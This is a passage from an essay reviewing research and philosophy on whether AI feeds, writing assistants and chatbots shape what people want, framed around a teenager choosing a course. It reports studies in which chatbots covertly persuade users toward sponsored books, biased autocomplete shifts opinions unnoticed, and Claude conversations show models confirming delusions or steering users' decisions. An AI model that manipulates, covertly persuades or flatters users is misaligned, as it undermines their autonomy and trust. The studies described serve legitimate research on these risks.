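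The later reports suggest that some people notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56.4% of the swaps at the time. The total rose to 92.1% with the swaps they identified later from a sheet of all the pairs, and they rarely picked out pairs that nobody had swapped. Their pupils also widened after swaps they hadn't mentioned, a sign of surprise. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of the procedure. With black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, the total fell to 71.7%.

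Choice blindness therefore seems to come partly from politeness and partly from poor memory for strangers' faces. But eight of the ten silent participants said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. People can easily explain a choice they didn't make, so Mira's ability to explain her interest in design is weak evidence that her explanation is correct.

### Making up your mind

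The philosopher Richard Moran argues that the right way to find out what you think or want is often to look at the world rather than inward. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain, for example, looks at the sky. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran extends this idea to wants that depend on reasons. On his view, Mira settles whether she wants to be a designer by considering what would be good about being one. When she reaches a conclusion, she has made up her mind rather than discovered a want that was already there.

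Moran contrasts this with learning about yourself as an outsider would. A patient might accept her analyst's evidence that she feels betrayed by her brother, yet find no reason to feel that way when she thinks about him. She knows about the feeling but can't yet speak for it as her own. Mira would be in a similar position if she inferred from four hundred clips in her viewing history that she must want to be a designer.

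Some wants don't respond to reasons. Mira can decide that another clip would be a waste of time and still want to watch it. But Moran's account seems right about how people reach an answer when choosing a career, and it explains why Mira's own answer has an authority that a prediction lacks.

But deliberation doesn't reveal where the reasons came from. Mira can weigh every reason she can think of without knowing that a chatbot or a feed supplied most of them. Experiments on writing with AI show how easily this happens.

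### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, in which a slanted language model suggested how to continue people's posts about social media. When the suggestions favoured social media, 45% of the model's users later said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of people who had written alone.

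Few participants noticed the model's slant. Those who disagreed with the model noticed it more often than those who agreed, but fewer of them thought it had influenced their argument (20%, against 34%). Noticing a bias may reassure people that it hasn't affected them.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a larger study, with 2,582 participants, in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who used a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Those who accepted none of its suggestions shifted too. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded people's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how far each person moved. They told some participants about the bias before the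 writing task and others immediately afterwards, but neither group shifted any less. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the assistant's users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why people miss the influence. The researchers interviewed 19 people who had just written with an opinionated assistant, replaying each session to prompt their memories. The suggestions often arrived before the writers had finished a thought, so they stopped thinking of what to say and judged the suggestion instead. Most asked themselves whether they agreed with it. One writer had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms because "they weren't wrong". Writers felt in control because they could reject or edit anything.

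This is close to the kind of deliberation Moran describes, and the writers may have done it honestly. They could defend each suggestion they accepted. But they had considered whether each point was true, not whether they would have raised it themselves, and the choice of points affected the conclusion.

### Books that a chatbot promoted

Those experiments measured opinions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to measuring wants by letting 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways. They then asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of those guesses that were correct, with anyone who noticed no bias scored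 as zero.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

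Because the sponsorship was random, we can roughly estimate how many choices the persuasion caused. Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 26.8% to 61.2%, a difference of 34.4 points. So at least about 56% (34.4/61.2) of the people who chose a sponsored book after persuasion would have chosen an unsponsored one from the neutral chatbot. But only 22.3% of everyone the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias. Those who did were good at identifying the promoted books, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias in the first place.

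Salvi and colleagues also tested how much people wanted the books they had chosen by offering them a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so most of those who had wanted their book still wanted it. On Colburn's account, they may now want it for reasons of their own, but that doesn't show that they had such reasons when they chose it. Standing by a choice is also easy when only a dollar is at stake, and many readers may have been nearly indifferent between several books.

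### Accepting wrong answers

A person can also adopt an AI system's conclusion without judging it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender". Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

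Most participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly set it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

When people in that experiment consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, people accepted the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases and corrected it in 19.7%. In the other 7.1%, they rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong. These figures overstate how often the chatbot misled people, since many would have made the same mistake alone. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of the harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

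People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3% for people without it, even though about half the answers the chatbot was set to give were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. These participants accepted 57.9% of the wrong answers they received and rejected wrong answers about twice as often as the control group. The researchers tested payment and feedback only together, so either one might have produced most of the improvement.

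These findings apply to wants only by analogy, because the puzzles had right answers. Nobody can mark Mira's choice of course as incorrect a few seconds after she makes it, so she can't use the remedy that worked best in the experiment. But she knows far more about her own life than most people know about trick questions, and she may examine advice about it more closely. The rise in confidence is still a reason for caution, because if she feels surer about design after talking to a chatbot, the conversation alone may be the cause.

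### Feeling steered

Researchers have less direct evidence about whether people can sense a feed's influence. In a 2015 study, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 didn't know the site filtered their friends' posts. When the researchers showed them the missing posts, some realised they had misjudged their friendships. They had taken a friend's absence from the feed as a sign that the friend wasn't close to them, when the site had filtered out the friend's posts.

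Mira knows that software selects her videos, but this may not help her tell where a new interest came from. Angela Lee and colleagues interviewed TikTok users for a 2022 paper, *The Algorithmic Crystal*, and found that they often saw the feed as a reflection of themselves that changed as they did. Someone who thinks of her feed this way will tend to assume that she already had a new interest before the feed reflected it, even if the feed helped create it.

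Feeling steered is also not a reliable sign of influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), people who had used a covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more inclined than a control group to think the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale), though their political views had barely changed. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who had both user reviews and AI summaries to guide them underestimated the summaries' influence. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as people ranked them that way. Rahman and colleagues also found that people's perceptions of the AI did not predict how far their values shifted.

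Even people who recognise an influence may not resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI used participants' personal information in its arguments about how to rank three stocks. Some participants realised this without being told and said they felt more influenced, but they still changed their rankings. People can also resist an influence without becoming more aware of it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from manipulative tactics in conversations with AI. Warnings shown at the moment of manipulation made people less likely to comply, but no more likely to say they had noticed the tactics.

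Warnings reduced how much people absorbed an AI's bias in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, but had no effect in Williams-Ceci's study. The tasks may explain the difference. In Vicente and Matute's earlier study, people classified images by clear rules and could see when the AI was wrong. A one-sided essay may contain no mistake to catch, because each sentence can be reasonable even though the selection is biased. Mira's feed is more like the essay, since every clip in it might have been accurate.

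### Evidence from outside

Introspection is unreliable here, so Mira would need other evidence. Interviews by Bhat and colleagues suggest that records can help. One writer, watching a replay of his own session, said he could see that he had moved away from his original neutral position, though he was happy with the result.

The most useful records would date from before the winter. If Mira had filled a sketchbook with lettering two years earlier, the feed couldn't have started her interest, although it might have strengthened it. A weekly log of what the feed showed her would make the order of events clearer. If the design clips multiplied only after she began searching for typefaces, the feed was at first responding to her searches. If the clips came first, they may have prompted her searches. But order alone can't settle the matter, because someone may be about to discover an interest anyway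 when the first clip appears.

Other people can supply evidence too, but their observations are worth more than their theories about causes. Mira's art teacher might remember that Mira stayed behind to finish a poster when she was 15, which Mira may have forgotten. If the teacher adds that the phone must have put the idea of a career into Mira's head, that is a theory, and Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest it would be no better than Mira's own.

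The strongest evidence would come from comparing people like Mira who had seen different feeds. If many more of those who received design clips came to want a career in design, the calculation from the book experiment would show roughly how many of them wanted one because of the clips. Mira could then estimate the probability that she was one of them, but she couldn't know for certain. She can't make this comparison herself, but a company that tested different feeds on its users could, and it would then have better evidence than she does about the source of her interest.

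### Whether people could learn

People may be able to get better at judging an AI's influence. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who used ChatGPT with a reflection step showed less self-serving bias in explaining their results than students who used it freely. The two groups' average scores on a measure of this bias were 0.21 and 0.42, respectively. The study shows that reflection can make people fairer in assigning credit and blame, but it doesn't show that they can trace a want to its source.

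An experiment could test that directly. Several hundred people would use a video feed controlled by researchers for six weeks. For each person, the researchers would pick 20 unfamiliar crafts and occupations and randomly choose ten to show far more often than the rest. Participants would rate their interest in all 20 before and after. Because the choice was random, comparing the change in ratings for promoted and unpromoted topics would show how much the feed had raised interest on average. Participants would then estimate how much the feed had affected their interest in each topic.

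One group of participants would make their estimates from memory alone. A second group would also see their earlier ratings and a log of what they had watched. A third group would see the same records, and the researchers would tell them how accurate their estimates were after each of several rounds. In a final round, all three groups would judge a new set of topics without feedback. Strangers would make the same estimates using only the records.

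If the people with records did better than those relying on memory, but no better than the strangers, the improvement would be due to the records, and introspection would have added nothing. If they also did better than the strangers, they would have some private knowledge of what had influenced them. If the third group was still the most accurate in the final round, people could learn to use such evidence on wants they hadn't examined before.

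The scoring would have to penalise false alarms, because someone who blamed the feed for every new interest would identify all the ones it had strengthened but also wrongly blame it for the rest. The researchers should also ask participants which interests they meant to keep, since a person can correctly trace a want to the feed and still be glad to have it.

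## What happens when people hand personal choices to AI?

People ask chatbots to make personal decisions for them more often than they realise. In a large British trial, three-quarters of those who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later said they had followed its advice. Some people regret what they did with an AI system's help, although researchers rarely find clear cases of this in conversation records. Nobody has yet tracked people long enough to learn whether handing over many choices makes them worse at working out what they want.

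### Asking for a verdict

Mira could ask a chatbot what to consider when comparing the two courses, or she could ask which one to take. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts personal questions by this difference. It defines using a chatbot as an "oracle" as asking it for an interpretation, a moral judgement, a decision or the finished text of a personal message. Asking for several possible interpretations, arguments on each side, a range of options or changes to one's own draft doesn't count.

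The researchers' software classified 140,834 messages from 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. For any given person, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. Someone who began with oracle requests as half of her personal questions would reach 58% a year later. People also sent about twice as many messages each year, so the number of oracle requests more than doubled.

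Participants misjudged how they used AI. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions third among eight personal uses, but it was the most common. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent use. After seeing the results, 25 said they used AI about as much as they wanted, 23 said they used it too much, and 4 said too little. Nineteen said they intended to make fewer oracle requests. The group was small and unusual, since everyone in it already used AI for personal questions and was willing to share the results. Cheng and colleagues also didn't check whether people followed the AI's answers or later cut down.

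### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Asking an AI for a verdict does no harm if the verdict suits the person who asked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which the verdict might not suit that person. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

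They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't true to her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. An AI system can contribute by distorting any of the three. Anthropic illustrates this with someone deciding whether to quit a job:

- **Reality distortion.** Claude gives him false ideas about his suitability for other work.
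- **Value judgement distortion.** He starts to weigh job titles and pay above the creative fulfilment he actually cares about.
- **Action distortion.** Claude drafts a cover letter that stresses qualifications he isn't sure of and leaves out what really motivates him, and he sends it unchanged.

One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion, so no researcher had to read private conversations. The table summarises the scale and gives the approximate rates Anthropic published.

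| Level | Reality | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Claude leaves a small factual error uncorrected (1 in 60) | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values (1 in 70) | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) |
| Moderate | Claude supports a questionable belief (1 in 245) | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions (1 in 113) |
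| Severe | Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up (1 in 1,300) | The user systematically relies on its moral judgement (1 in 2,100) | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life (1 in 6,000) |

The model's ratings were within one level of a human rater's in more than 95% of test cases. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are rough.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate or severe level on at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development and, according to Anthropic's chart, for education and career, which would include Mira's question about courses. But the education and career category includes more than a third of all conversations, and many of them are probably about homework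 or job applications rather than what someone wants to do with her life.

In the worst cases of action distortion, people asked Claude for every line of a romantic exchange. Claude supplied the wording, emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and they came back for the next message. In the worst cases of value judgement distortion, Claude labelled people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told them to leave. Users usually asked for the script or the verdict and accepted it with little argument, so an AI system could end up making people's decisions without ever pressuring them.

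### Potential harm and actual harm

These ratings measure a conversation's potential to cause distortion. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, which creates a risk even if she uses her position well. To tell whether a conversation did distort someone's actions, researchers would need to know what the person valued and what they did next, and a transcript seldom contains either.

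The team therefore looked for signs in what people wrote, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations (0.048%) and of actual action distortion in about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%). In the action distortion cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Some said afterwards "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". They were disowning something they had done, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does, although nothing had forced them to do it.

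Regret is an imperfect sign of inauthentic action, because someone may regret a message only because it got a cold reply. Many cases must also go unrecorded. By the published rates, only about one in fifty conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion contained signs that it had happened. The other users may have been content with what they did, or some may have been unhappy and never come back to tell Claude.

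The researchers found no actual value judgement distortion in the main sample. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because they could detect it only if a person recognised the change and mentioned it in the same conversation. As Buijsman and colleagues point out, someone whose values have changed may see nothing to repair. If Mira had come to care more about prestige than about being useful, she might thank the chatbot for helping her think clearly. The researchers did find signs of such distortion in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated.

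In that second sample of more than 500,000 conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Approval was below average when a conversation contained signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been out of line with their values. It remained above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. People therefore seem to like handing over a decision at the time, but less so after living with the result.

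Because developers may train chatbots on such ratings, Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind used for Claude on 360 artificial conversations designed to prompt an AI system to take over. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest did not make this behaviour much more or less common. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were sending ratings.

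### Do people act on the advice?

Transcripts can't show how many people follow a chatbot's advice, but researchers can ask them later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 British adults by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

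The control group's figure is high because the chatbot also gave advice about hobbies. The trial didn't include a human adviser, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot more readily than they follow a friend. It also relied on what people said they had done, and some may have wanted to seem cooperative.

The researchers randomly varied how much the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, how specific its advice was, and whether it had personal information about the user. Only personal information made a reliable difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the chatbot had only basic facts about each user and some questionnaire answers. An assistant that remembers a year of Mira's conversations would have much more information about her.

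People also followed advice about serious matters. Another AI model rated how consequential the chatbot's main suggestion was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. When the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice. The researchers found no reliable link between stakes and compliance, but they didn't assign people to high or low stakes, so other differences between the conversations may have hidden a link.

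People who acted on the chatbot's advice were not necessarily reckless. Only 0.09% of its replies were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them, so people may have judged the remaining advice correctly. The trial can't show whether they would have rejected bad advice, though Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that many people accept a chatbot's mistakes.

Following the advice brought no measurable lasting benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than people who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better. A three-week follow-up is also too short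 to judge a career decision, which might make someone anxious for the first month even if they are glad of it for years afterward.

### When an agent makes the selection

In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) compared AI agents' choices with people's own. They asked 348 people to pick 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books and podcasts, then had AI agents pick the same number from the same lists. A generic agent had no information about the person, while a personalised agent had a 20-line summary drawn from the person's ChatGPT history.

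The researchers measured how distinctive each selection was, meaning how far it favoured less popular items. They also measured its variety, both by how evenly the items were spread across categories such as comedy and drama and by how much they differed in content. The table compares the agents' selections with people's own, in standard deviations.

| Agent | Distinctiveness | Spread across categories | Difference in content |
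|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalised | +0.74 | No reliable difference | −0.18 |

The generic agent mostly picked popular items, so its users would have ended up with similar lists, although each list was slightly more varied than a person's own. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people chose for themselves, but the items on each list were more alike. Both kinds of lost variety grew when an agent picked items one at a time instead of all at once.

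In an earlier study by the same team, however, based on pages that 1,000 people followed on Facebook, both agents favoured popular pages and covered a narrower range of topics, and the personalised agent narrowed the range more. Agents therefore make choices both blander and narrower in some settings but not in others.

A narrower selection could affect what people want as well as what they choose, since Della Lena and colleagues' model implies that people learn little about their tastes from options similar to those they already know. Matz and colleagues didn't test this. Their participants didn't have to watch the films or read the books, and the main comparison can't show whether people would have enjoyed the agent's picks more than their own.

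### Why people hand choices over

The most obvious reason people hand personal choices to AI is to save effort. The journalist Kashmir Hill, whom Matz and colleagues quote, found that automated advisers saved her time and spared her from constantly making choices, but she thought they were making her tastes more ordinary.

Delegation can also produce better options. The personalised agent found less popular films and books than people found on their own, and some of these may have suited those people well. In the British trial, people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a useful adviser suggests things people wouldn't have thought of.

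Some people also hand over choices to relieve pressure. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants suspected that "decision overwhelm" made her want something else to take care of her choices. Another asked AI to decide when life was stressful, then went back to working things out alone when it calmed down. That seems a sensible use of help, as long as life does calm down. People also lean on doctors, parents and friends in a crisis, and Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harmful in itself. They also don't count every lost skill as harmful, such as navigating by the stars when a satellite map will do.

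Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks the relief of handing over choices will tempt people to give up too much. He imagines an AI system far wiser than people that acts only in their interests. People who insisted on choosing for themselves would get worse results, so choosing would come to look irrational and people would lose the skill. Krook compares this to putting all of humanity under a legal guardian, and assumes no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy.

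He defends that assumption by noting that nobody now accepts the old claim that slavery was justified because some slaves were happy. But slaves were held by force, whereas people who delegate their choices can usually stop. The comparison becomes more troubling if people can no longer go back to choosing for themselves, or no longer see why they would want to.

### Dependence that feels like a preference

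Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, predict that this could happen. In their theory, people who hand a task to AI get less practice at it, and beyond some threshold they find it hard to take the task back. They feel less confident, tolerate uncertainty badly and put off trying. The final stage is "preference inversion", in which people experience their dependence as something they prefer. Three conditions must hold together:

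- the person prefers to go on delegating;
- she can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard;
- she discounts or denies the loss.

Delegation is rational, by contrast, when a person prefers AI because it has an advantage over her, and she either could still do the task herself or accurately recognises what she has given up. Suppose that at 30 Mira lets an assistant plan all her free time. If she could still plan a good weekend without it, she prefers it for convenience. If she couldn't, but knows this and thinks the trade worthwhile, her choice is still rational. If she couldn't but insisted that she had lost nothing, that would be preference inversion.

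Preference inversion is a theoretical prediction, and Margondai and colleagues report no cases of it. Their evidence concerns skills such as navigation and medical diagnosis. In one study, after several months of routinely using AI, doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies than they had before. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that several of the studies they cite are correlational, and that people relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it.

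The criteria are useful because they allow for users who are content and unharmed. Without the test of ability, a critic could take Mira's satisfaction as proof of how badly she had been affected, and nothing she said could count against it. But the criteria are harder to apply to wants than to colonoscopies, because there is no agreed standard for choosing how to spend a weekend. They also don't cover people who never had the ability. A 17-year-old who has always asked a chatbot what to do can't notice a loss of ability, and she may be right to say that she hasn't lost any.

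### What long-term data would have to show

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks, and the researchers measured every week whether people preferred advice from AI or humans. This is a useful starting point, but a growing preference for AI advice could be rational. To find out whether people had become less able to form their own wants, researchers would also have to observe how they choose without AI.

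Margondai and colleagues propose comparing matched groups with and without AI over time and regularly testing everyone unaided. They expect ability to hold up for a while and then drop sharply, whereas an ordinary loss of skill would be gradual. They warn that averages could hide the difference, because people would reach their thresholds at different times. Three invented people, each scored out of 100, show why:

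| Month | Person A | Person B | Person C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 70 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| 18 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The average falls by a steady 20 points every six months, even though each person's ability collapses all at once. Researchers would therefore have to follow individuals to see the collapse.

Researchers would also need to test how well people work out what they want. Every few months, participants could choose without AI between activities that were new to them, such as a pottery class, a climbing session and an evening at a food bank. They would write down what they hoped to get out of the choice, rank the activities, and rank them again a week later in response to a reworded question. They would then try their first choice and another activity picked at random. People who are good at working out what they want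 should give reasons of their own, rank the activities in much the same order both times, and usually be happier with their first choice than with the random activity.

For two years, one group would have a chatbot that made decisions for them, another would have one that only asked questions and set out options, and a third would have none. If only the first group got worse at the test, the likely cause would be handing over decisions rather than talking to AI in general. If its members recovered after a few months of choosing for themselves, they would have been out of practice rather than permanently weaker. Taking the tests also gives people practice, so additional participants should take only the last one.

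Keeping the groups apart would be difficult, because people could use other chatbots at home. Even people who never used one would live among people who did. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that decisions made with AI can together create new social norms, which then influence everyone.

Teenagers would need a separate comparison. An adult who delegates too much might lose an ability she once had, but Mira is still developing hers, and Mill held that people develop it by making choices. Her score might never fall, so the warning sign would be a slower rise than among other 17-year-olds who were deciding more for themselves.

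## What education can do

Mira is choosing a course at an age when much of what she cares about is still taking shape. Philosophers have debated for decades whether schools should help people her age form their own wants, but few studies have tested whether schools can do this.

Someone who suspects that a feed has changed her can compare her present wants with how she used to live, but a teenager has less past to draw on than an adult. *The ethics of Wegovy*, an article on medical care for children, explains this through the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's idea of a practical identity, a coherent and lasting sense of who you are and which commitments you couldn't give up. On many accounts of autonomy, people govern themselves from that identity, and many children don't yet have one. This is a problem for Frankfurt's test, because Mira's endorsement of design may be as new as the want being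 tested. But she still has some autonomy, which *Welfare paternalism and the paradox of protection* describes as developing gradually and depending on the people around a child.

Most people of Mira's age now ask AI some of their questions. In November 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported a survey by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. The survey covered 15,925 people in 16 countries, according to *Исследование* (Век, 2026). Of these 15- to 22-year-olds, 68% had asked AI for advice, 82% had used it to look up information and 33% had used it as a companion. Daily use ranged from 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain to almost 40% in Brazil.

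The 68% figure doesn't separate questions about careers from other questions. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* gives a hint about careers, finding that 39% of American adults who used AI companions had consulted one about a career or education decision. Gallup also found that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have none of the kinds of friendship it asked about. The survey can't show whether one caused the other, but a teacher is often the most likely person to be that adult.

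### The right to an open future

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known argument for protecting a young person's choices before she can make them. As Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, a child can't exercise some rights, such as the right to choose a religion, until adulthood, but other people can violate those rights years earlier. In Feinberg's example, cutting off the legs of a two-month-old baby who can't yet walk would violate, in advance, the baby's right to walk down a public street. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust", and he called the whole set the child's right to an open future.

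Feinberg's test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, describes Justice William Douglas's dissent, which argued that a child might want to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer". Feinberg also wrote that an education for only one way of life closes off the others. Yet he accepted the ruling because he thought two more years of school would matter little to the children but might endanger the survival of the Amish. Bandman finds this inconsistent, since a child who leaves school at 14 may never go back. He would replace the right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom.

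Feinberg sometimes wrote that children should reach adulthood with as many options as possible. Millum shows that this standard is too demanding. He imagines a mother who takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons. Her move makes him less likely to become a musician, but it hardly violates his rights. A milder version would require only a reasonable range of options. Millum finds that plausible, but somebody then has to decide which options matter, and the right itself provides no way to do so. *No right to an open future* (2025) also concludes that citing such a right obscures the considerations that count.

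The argument has a larger gap in Mira's case. Her feed closed no options, since she can still apply for nursing. It may have changed which option she preferred, but Millum argues that the right to an open future doesn't cover that. Adults have no general right to have their preferences left alone, so nobody can violate that right in advance, while they are children. Some ways of changing preferences are still wrong, such as hypnotising someone without her consent, and Millum thinks the judgement a teenager already has deserves some respect. But these objections are about how a want formed and don't depend on how many options remain.

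Feinberg suggested that the state should ideally let "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences" work on a child. A feed that ranks by predicted engagement does nearly the opposite, because it repeats whatever held the viewer's attention before. But few people would want a child's influences to be truly random, and Millum points out that most of us would criticise parents who left a child's moral feelings to develop by themselves. So the open-future argument gives a school good reason to show Mira more occupations than her feed does, but much less guidance on how far it may influence what she wants.

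### Callan and Brighouse on schooling

The philosophers of education Eamonn Callan and Harry Brighouse address wants more directly by asking whether pupils can examine what others have taught them to value. In *Creating Citizens* (1997), Callan warns against "ethical servility", in which a child's upbringing leaves her with an ignorant dislike of every way of life but one, so that she can't seriously consider the others. She can keep her parents' faith without being servile. Schinkel writes in *Compulsory Autonomy-Promoting Education* (2010) that Callan thinks no government is legitimate without the free consent of autonomous citizens, and that he also values autonomy for its own sake.

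Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, also starts from consent. If schools train children to approve of the state, their approval as adults is poor evidence that the state deserves it. He compares the extreme case to putting a "loyalty drug" in the water supply. He concludes that schools may teach civic values only if they also direct pupils' critical attention to those values. Teaching pupils how to question what they have learned isn't enough if they are never encouraged to question the school's own teaching.

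The loyalty drug resembles the feed that first keeps Mira scrolling and then makes her glad of it. Brighouse's remedy is scrutiny after the fact, which suits a school well because nobody can undo the winter Mira spent watching clips.

Brighouse distinguishes education that facilitates autonomy from education that promotes it. A school that facilitates autonomy teaches pupils how to examine a way of life and lets them decide whether to use that skill. Brighouse claims that in societies like ours these skills are likely to help people live well, whatever they think a good life is. Schinkel classifies this as a fairly modest claim.

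### Schools implant wants too

A school that tries to protect pupils from outside influence also influences them. It rewards punctuality and ambition, and by 17 Mira has spent far more hours in classrooms than with her feed. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls the parents' version of this problem the liberal dilemma of childrearing. Raising children largely means shaping their values, but liberals usually think it is wrong to impose values on other people.

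*Educating for Autonomy* (Abdullayeva, 2020) reconstructs a paradox that the philosopher R. S. Peters saw here. Small children can't yet follow reasons, so adults have to train them in habits and hand down ideas that the children never chose. In Peters's words, children enter "the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". He thought this could work because some habits are intelligent. Someone who takes her shoes off at the door to keep the floor clean can see when she doesn't need to, unlike someone who does it by rote. Abdullayeva objects that even an intelligent habit may not be the child's own. She turns to the idea of the open future for a better solution, but if Millum is right about its limits, it can't solve the paradox without an account of which influences are acceptable.

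The objection is right that no school is neutral, but Brighouse's condition still distinguishes between influences in practice. A teacher who tells Mira that people should choose their own careers can then spend ten minutes on the best case against that view. A company that earns more the longer she watches has little reason to show her the best case against its feed.

### Families that don't prize autonomy

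Suppose Mira's classmate Daniel expects to take over his parents' farm. They need him, and he thinks a decent son would do it. A lesson that treats this as a failure to think for himself would insult him and his family. Tes' *Ideas that deserve to flourish* raises the general objection to Brighouse that making autonomy a goal of schooling may impose one liberal set of beliefs on everybody.

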